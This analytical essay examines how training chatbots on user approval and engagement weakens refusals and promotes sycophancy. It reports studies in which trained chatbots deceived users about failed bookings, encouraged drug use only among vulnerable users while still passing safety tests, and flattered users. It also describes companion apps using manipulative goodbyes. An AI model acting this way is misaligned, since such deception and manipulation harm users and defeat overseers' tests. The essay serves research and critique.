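Short tests pose almost the same problem for chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that a developer who adjusts a language model, or its standing instructions, may also struggle to predict from a week of data how many people will be using the product in six months. Product staff who moved from social media companies to AI companies have also brought their metrics with them.

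When Facebook adopted its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric, it shifted its focus from time spent to comments, partly because it thought conversation was healthier. It then discovered that people also comment when they are angry. A chatbot company that replaces minutes of use with thumbs-up ratings could similarly end up with a metric that only sounds better.

Other parts of this history depend on how feeds work. A feed chooses among other people's posts, and those people adapt to what it promotes, as the Polish party did. Because a chatbot writes its own answers, publishers don't compete to supply it with angrier ones.

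A feed can also enforce a limit without users noticing, because another post takes the place of the one demoted. Someone whose request a chatbot refuses notices immediately and, as Kireyev found, is often less likely to continue. Each refusal therefore probably reduces use more than each demotion does. However, a chatbot can offer a safer answer to the same question, which a feed can't do.

Limits in a feed are also easier to find and change than limits in a language model. Facebook's engineers could remove the weight on comments for political posts and keep it for photos of dogs. A language model has no single weight like this for dangerous requests, and training can change its refusals without anyone intending it.

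## Does training on users' approval weaken a model's own limits?

Training on users' approval can weaken a model's refusals even if no manager decides to relax them. Small experiments show this clearly. The effect was in the same direction but small in a test at Meta, where a separate safety reward worked against it.

### From a thumbs-down to a weaker refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account. The chatbot rightly refuses, and the user clicks thumbs down. Other people rate such refusals the same way, so a scoring model trained on their ratings predicts low approval for refusals. In the next round of reinforcement learning, refusals get lower rewards than answers, and the chatbot becomes less likely to refuse.

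At Meta, Han and colleagues built a model to predict whether users would send a heart in response to a message from the assistant. The model sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users seldom send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far a reward can move a model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training strikes the best balance between raising the reward and staying close to the original model. The probability of each reply then becomes

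new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z.

Here r is the reply's reward, β is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from work on sycophancy, but it applies to any behavior.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 9 to 1. The reward is 0.2 for a refusal and 0.6 for an answer. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds by e^(5 × (0.2 − 0.6)), or about 0.135, and the refusal rate falls to 55%. If β is 10, the refusal rate falls to 14%.

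This model already gave the dangerous answer one time in ten, so the training could reinforce it. A model that refused 9,999 times in 10,000 would still refuse about 99.9% of the time after the same training with β at 5. Training on approval is therefore most likely to weaken refusals that were already inconsistent.

### The weight at which the answer flips

A company can combine approval with a separate score for safety. Let w be the weight on approval:

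reward = (1 − w) × safety + w × approval.

In this invented example, a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for approval. A dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and 0.8 for approval. An answer to a borderline request, such as a general question about how burglars choose houses, scores 0.8 for both.

| Weight on approval (w) | Refusal | Dangerous answer | Borderline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
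| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The model learns to give the borderline answer once w passes 0.22, and the dangerous one once w passes 0.59. The first change may be an improvement, since many borderline requests are harmless. But the safety score comes from another model, which makes mistakes. If that model gave the dangerous answer a safety score of 0.8, the dangerous answer would also score highest once w passes 0.22, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the mistake, as Cursor's Composer did with flaws in its reward.

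Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does in its safe-completion training, would remove the second threshold but would not protect against a wrong safety score.

### What happened at Meta

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on users of Meta's assistant. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with the version trained at 0, the version at 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts and the version at 0.3 received 28% more. The rate of safety violations was 11.4% at 0, 12.8% at 0.1 and 12.7% at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell at 0.1 and further at 0.3.

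Violations therefore rose by about an eighth, but tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further. One likely reason is that Meta trained for hearts on ordinary users' prompts and for safety on separate prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, instead of adding the scores for each reply as in the example above. This meant the safety reward always had its own share of the training.

The third version began to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", another way to gain approval, because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation.

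### The 2% who are easy to influence

An earlier experiment shows what can happen when some users reward harmful replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the Llama model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

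In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave worse ratings if it admitted this. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and lying that bookings had gone through.

Not every therapy user would reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

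The experiment shows that the harmful behavior can appear even when exploitable users are uncommon. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers designed them to be exploitable. The behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Later studies included real users, as at Meta, and audiences not designed to reward harm.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

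El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons.

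The table shows how often another language model found harmful content before and after training with the second method.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Election disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
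| Social media disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one post, Qwen raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But some of the paper's best-known figures sound larger than they are. The "188.6%" increase in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the same training reduced Llama's disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

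It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more popular after training, winning 50.5% of contests against the untrained model's, yet they misrepresented products more often. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on harmless data often weakens refusals and truthfulness. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so they can't separate this side effect of training from the effect of competition. A third model trained on the losing messages would have helped to separate them.

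They did check one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). That suggests simulated customers can predict what real ones like, but it doesn't show that people liked the misleading pitches in particular.

These experiments are good evidence of how training on approval affects a model's limits and in which direction it usually moves them, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. The researchers used small models and chose situations in which harmful replies could win approval, whereas a commercial developer uses several rewards at once and has staff who look for problems. Larger models may be protected by refusing more consistently, but they may also be better at working out what pleases each user. Meta's result is better evidence of the effect's size, though it covers one company and one kind of feedback.

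### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Training on users' approval can teach a model to flatter only if people reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. One version of the model endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved.

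People who got the endorsement rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Across the three experiments, they rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced they were right, and in the live conversations they were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions but did not track whether they came back. They also did not test a neutral version, so participants may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery.

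In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without labels. Of these people, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering model, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

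Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may depend on their having compared the flattering model with a disapproving one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the flattering model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model.

Other results suggest that more flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini to discuss policy or improve an email. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the two flattering versions higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. A company relying on approval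 ratings might therefore have a reason not to make this model more candid, but no reason to make it more flattering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes experiments in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust because people found it insincere.

The preference for agreement is also weak in the ratings that developers train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between replies. For each collection, they calculated how often people chose the reply that agreed with the user more, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the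 user was right.

When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values favored the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. What a model learns from approval therefore depends partly on whom the developer asks and how. Training can also amplify a small preference. Under a formula from Shapira and colleagues, a reward advantage of 0.05 raises the odds of agreement by 65% when β is 10.

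### Ignoring anger at justified refusals

A developer can also try to correct users' ratings before training on them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a scoring model from WildChat, one of the collections of real conversations that Kireyev used to study refusals. They looked at what each user wrote next rather than at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, about 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

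A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five classes: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues reclassified some neutral messages as positive because they closely resembled a positive message nearby in the same conversation, and dropped the rest. That left about 186,000 examples with quality labels from 1 to 4. Their scoring model estimates the probability that a reply deserves more than each of the three lower labels, and its reward is

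R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

Before training their two scoring models, Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to recheck the rejections and corrections. They corrected the label wherever it classified a user as objecting to a justified refusal. This changed only about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data, but had a large effect on the smaller scoring model.

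| Test of the scoring model | With the refusal check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the check, the scoring model rated answers above refusals for almost all requests. With the check, it separated harmful from harmless requests better overall, but it rated a refusal above a helpful answer for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. A chatbot trained on these scores might refuse too many harmless requests.

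An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, judges which refusals are justified, rather than the users or a human reviewer. Peng and colleagues inspected 100 examples from the finished data and found little noise. But a random sample of that size would contain only 0.3 corrected labels on average, so it provides almost no evidence about them. If the model is too strict, it will discard the complaints about over-refusal that a company needs in order to fix the problem.

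Peng and colleagues also used the larger scoring model to train a small Llama model, raising its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and writing, but not safety, so they can't show whether the model still refused the requests it had refused before.

### Other repairs

Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbot's scores on standard safety tests still improved, which could have reassured a developer who relied on them.

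The researchers also had a language model veto harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking experiment, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the veto model to detect.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before training, so the model keeps as much as possible of what it learned from approval. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a reliable way to detect such replies. Its usefulness in a commercial product is still untested.

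Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasize values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data does not reward agreement where users need correction. Training can also weaken safety behavior for reasons unrelated to approval. Bach and colleagues report that leaving out the training examples that would change the model most preserves much more of that behavior.

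A more ambitious idea is to reward what benefits users later instead of what pleases them now, because flattery's drawbacks can take time to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with an AI model for three weeks. Those with the flattering version felt better after each conversation, but they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

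Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, would be a poor substitute for such a measure. People in the flattering group became relatively more inclined to take their problems to the AI model, so the result might have looked like a success if judged by retention. Retention is also hard to train on. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but they warn that long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

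Finally, a company can refuse to release a version that fails a test. Han and colleagues suggest blocking versions that users are predicted to like less, because across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average predicted hearts on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. On its own, this test could block a version because it had regained some justified refusals. They recommend combining it with checks on safety and accuracy.

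Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. General tests would probably have missed the therapy chatbot that harmed only 2% of its users. To catch it, a tester would need conversations like those it was trained on, including some with the kind of users it had learned to single out. The tester would also have to report the results for those users separately.

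## What happened when chatbots were tuned to what users liked?

The best-documented commercial case of training a chatbot on user approval is GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI trained it heavily on users' choices, and it was very popular. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a version of GPT-4o, and the version that replaced it also flattered people. OpenAI spent the rest of the year trying to make ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users without losing the rest.

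### Millions of choices a day

OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI did this millions of times a day and used the choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method local user preference optimization, or LUPO.

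As at Meta, a scoring model learned to predict what users would like, and OpenAI trained the chatbot to score highly. In the textbook version of a scoring model that learns from such choices, every reply gets a score r, and the chance that a user prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose two replies are equally useful, but one compliments the user, and users pick that one 55% of the time. Its score is then 0.2 higher than the other reply's. Under the reinforcement learning formula from Shapira and colleagues, with β set to 10, a model that added the compliment half the time before training would add it 88% of the time afterward. OpenAI's formulas may differ.

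Training on these choices did little to improve GPT-4o's science and reasoning, but early versions did far better than staff expected on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. OpenAI had entered one of them there anonymously. Visitors to LM Arena make the same kind of choice that the model had been trained to win, which helps explain the result.

The number of daily users rose too. One person who worked on the model described the rise to Schechner and colleagues as "like a 'wow' bump". They give no figure, and GPT-4o also handled speech and images, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from LUPO. Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using the signals in later updates because users liked the results.

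### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One of them, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

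That month Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many candidates, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. The winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. It made better use of memory and newer data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

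OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no formal test for it before release. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with people who try to misuse a model. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH in what the company called a "vibe check" and warned that it felt off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

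OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on good test results or on a few people's unease. It launched HH because the test users had liked it, and said a week later that this "was the wrong call".

This is strong evidence that companies can put engagement metrics ahead of judgment, because OpenAI's account and its employees' accounts agree on the main point. The case fits the multitask problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, since OpenAI could measure users' daily return precisely but had no measure of flattery. Managers did not knowingly accept a harm in return for growth. Every formal test they ran had good results, and the objection was vague.

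### Back to a version that also flattered

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. ChatGPT told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

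Users did quickly punish the company for sycophancy, even though users in the A/B test had liked the same model. One likely reason is that an A/B test averages over everyone, so a small number of irritated people barely affect the result but can still embarrass a company in public. People may also enjoy compliments at first and tire of them later. The complaints don't show that most users disliked HH.

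OpenAI could also reverse the decision easily, because it had an older version ready, called GG, from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day therefore kept using a model that the company considered too flattering, though less so than HH.

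The consequences were serious for some people. In March, Altman and other leaders had begun to get emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Later the chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that could break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

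These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and OpenAI says the extent of AI's role is still unclear. The company was also poorly placed to find out, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

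In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable and more willing to dispute delusions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 reduced poor replies during mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o.

Many users found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The next month OpenAI began testing a system that passes sensitive or emotional messages to a more careful model, even in the middle of a chat with GPT-4o. Turley posted an explanation after "strong reactions" from GPT-4o's users (quoted in Willison, 2025).

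OpenAI retrained GPT-5 for these conversations in October, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The first and third columns of figures compare the new version with the August version of GPT-5, and the second compares it with GPT-4o.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor replies in live use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Share of replies that passed an automated test, August and October |
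|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The August version of GPT-5 had a less flattering tone, but that evidently wasn't enough, since the model passed only 27% of the hardest mental health conversations. Much of the improvement came after OpenAI wrote down what a good reply looks like and trained the model to give such replies.

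The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence, because OpenAI wrote the standards behind the other two columns. Clinicians rated GPT-5 clearly better than GPT-4o, but it still gave roughly half to three-fifths as many poor replies in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

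OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

Platformer also criticizes a reply that OpenAI published as a good example. In it, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people. The chatbot says it can't replace other people, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. The question invites the user to praise the chatbot and keep talking, although the reply is meant to reduce dependence.

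### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI declared two "code orange" emergencies in 2025. The first, in the spring, brought more staff and resources to the sycophancy problem. The second, in October, was about growth. Turley told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

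This happened in the same month as the mental health update, and it is unusually direct evidence that managers worried about how much usage a safer model was losing, although it isn't clear that Turley blamed the safety changes in particular. Users had complained about GPT-5's personality in general, and Google had just attracted many people with a new image generator. Google's Gemini chatbot grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to company figures cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*.

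Altman had meanwhile announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He said users would be able to choose its personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations with it.

In early December he declared a "code red" and paused side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks so that staff could improve ChatGPT. His memo said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena and asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of training data that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. The memo also called for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. In May OpenAI had written that this kind of memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so generally.

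OpenAI had reasons to think the second attempt would go better. By December it could test for sycophancy before a release, and it had promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review. Meta's test with predicted hearts suggests that a company can learn from approval without letting it dominate. Still, outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's balance, because they don't know how much weight it gives each signal.

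OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number at more than 900 million by late February. Missing a growth target gives a company more reason to look for limits it could relax, but it doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed any.

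### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though some business customers kept a form of access until April. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could still use it, because only paying customers had the option and they had to select it themselves.

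Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman the week before. Some GPT-4o users objected to the newer models' guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Others built their own versions through the API, where the model was still available.

This time OpenAI did not give in, which is some evidence that it will override users who are strongly attached to a model. But the decision was much easier than in August, when nearly everyone had been using GPT-4o until the day it disappeared. OpenAI had also acted on many of the complaints. It says they directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "preachy" replies.

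Some later safeguards seem to have barely reduced user approval. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference between replies with and without the summaries. Most users have nothing to object to when a safeguard changes only rare conversations. The earlier change of tone affected every conversation, which helps explain why it caused so much more anger.

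Whether ChatGPT is still sycophantic is disputed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think it is as bad as ever. The reporter's own tests suggested otherwise, but there were only five, too few to settle the question. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

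### What counts as healthy engagement?

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful.

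Someone who gets a clear explanation of a lab result in two minutes and comes back next month with another question is using ChatGPT well, and a company that measured use in minutes would undervalue that. But flattery can also bring people back. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH did best, so HH would have counted as a success under a definition of healthy engagement that relies on it.

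OpenAI had some evidence about heavy use a month before it released HH. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

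People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study. They also socialized less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start.

The study can't show that heavy use caused any of this, because participants chose how long to chat. A man whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for his loneliness in the first week would not correct for that. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop. The study also lasted only four weeks, and the average participant chatted for about five minutes a day, far less than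 the people in the Times's cases.

The study assigned the type of voice at random, and those results are more reassuring. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. Among people who spent similar amounts of time chatting, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, although these advantages faded with heavier use. This comparison is imperfect because the voice affected how long people talked, but it suggests that a design can raise use without making people worse off, at least at low levels of use. The study did not vary how much the chatbot flattered people, so the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence about flattery.

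### Apps that don't want to say goodbye

OpenAI had encountered emotional dependence years before ChatGPT. In 2020 its API customers included Replika, an app for creating an AI friend, and many Replika users fell in love with their companions. Some OpenAI employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use OpenAI's model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

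Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so most profit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and checked the replies for attempts to make the user stay.

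| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's overall figure of 37% would be 31% if it included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

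De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the others to what the companies want from their apps. That is plausible, but the audit shows only what the chatbots wrote, not why. A company might have written such lines into a character's instructions, though on some of these apps users create the characters. A model might also have learned them from training on engagement or from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay.

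The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. After a neutral farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement must refer to messages, since time rose only about sixfold. The other four tactics also worked, but less well.

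The hint of something unsaid kept people chatting out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, while the more forceful messages made some of them angry enough to argue. Among people who replied to a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An engagement metric would still have counted the manipulative messages as a success. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it does not seem to require a close relationship.

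The experiments did not measure whether people came back the next day. In a separate test, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after a message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, the average was 43, not clearly different from the neutral goodbye.

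The tactic that kept people longest was also one of those they objected to least. What people say about an imaginary app is weak evidence of what they would do, but this pattern is a problem for anyone who expects users to drive out harmful designs. In April 2025, GPT-4o's flattery became so obvious that users mocked it and OpenAI withdrew it. A company that relied on similar complaints to improve a companion app would probably remove the grabbed arm and keep the hint.

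## How do prices, free tiers and rate limits change the pressure?

The way a company charges affects which limits it has reason to loosen. A companion app gains little from keeping someone talking for another minute if that person has already paid for the month, but it gains more if it charges by the message or shows advertisements. A blocked request usually means lost revenue when customers pay by the token. A company that charges a flat fee may want to cap its heaviest users, but it still has to worry that a refusal will make a light user cancel.

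### What one more request is worth

Suppose someone uploads a contract of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000. Until the end of 2026, Google charges developers $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for its Gemini 3.8 Flash model, so this request would cost a developer 2.25 cents. Assume that the computing costs the provider 1 cent, and that advertising in a free product brings in 0.8 cents per request. (Those two figures are invented.)

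| Arrangement | Extra revenue (cents) | Computing cost (cents) | Gain before any learning (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | 2.25 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Flat subscription | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Free with advertising | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Free in exchange for training rights | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is the margin m from the strictness model, to which the learning value v is added. A company that gives the summary away in return for training rights gains only if it expects what it learns from the exchange to be worth more than a cent.

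Under token pricing, a limit that blocks the request costs the provider its 1.25-cent margin. Google's prices for this model double on January 1, 2027. If computing costs stayed the same, the loss from the same block would nearly triple to 3.5 cents.

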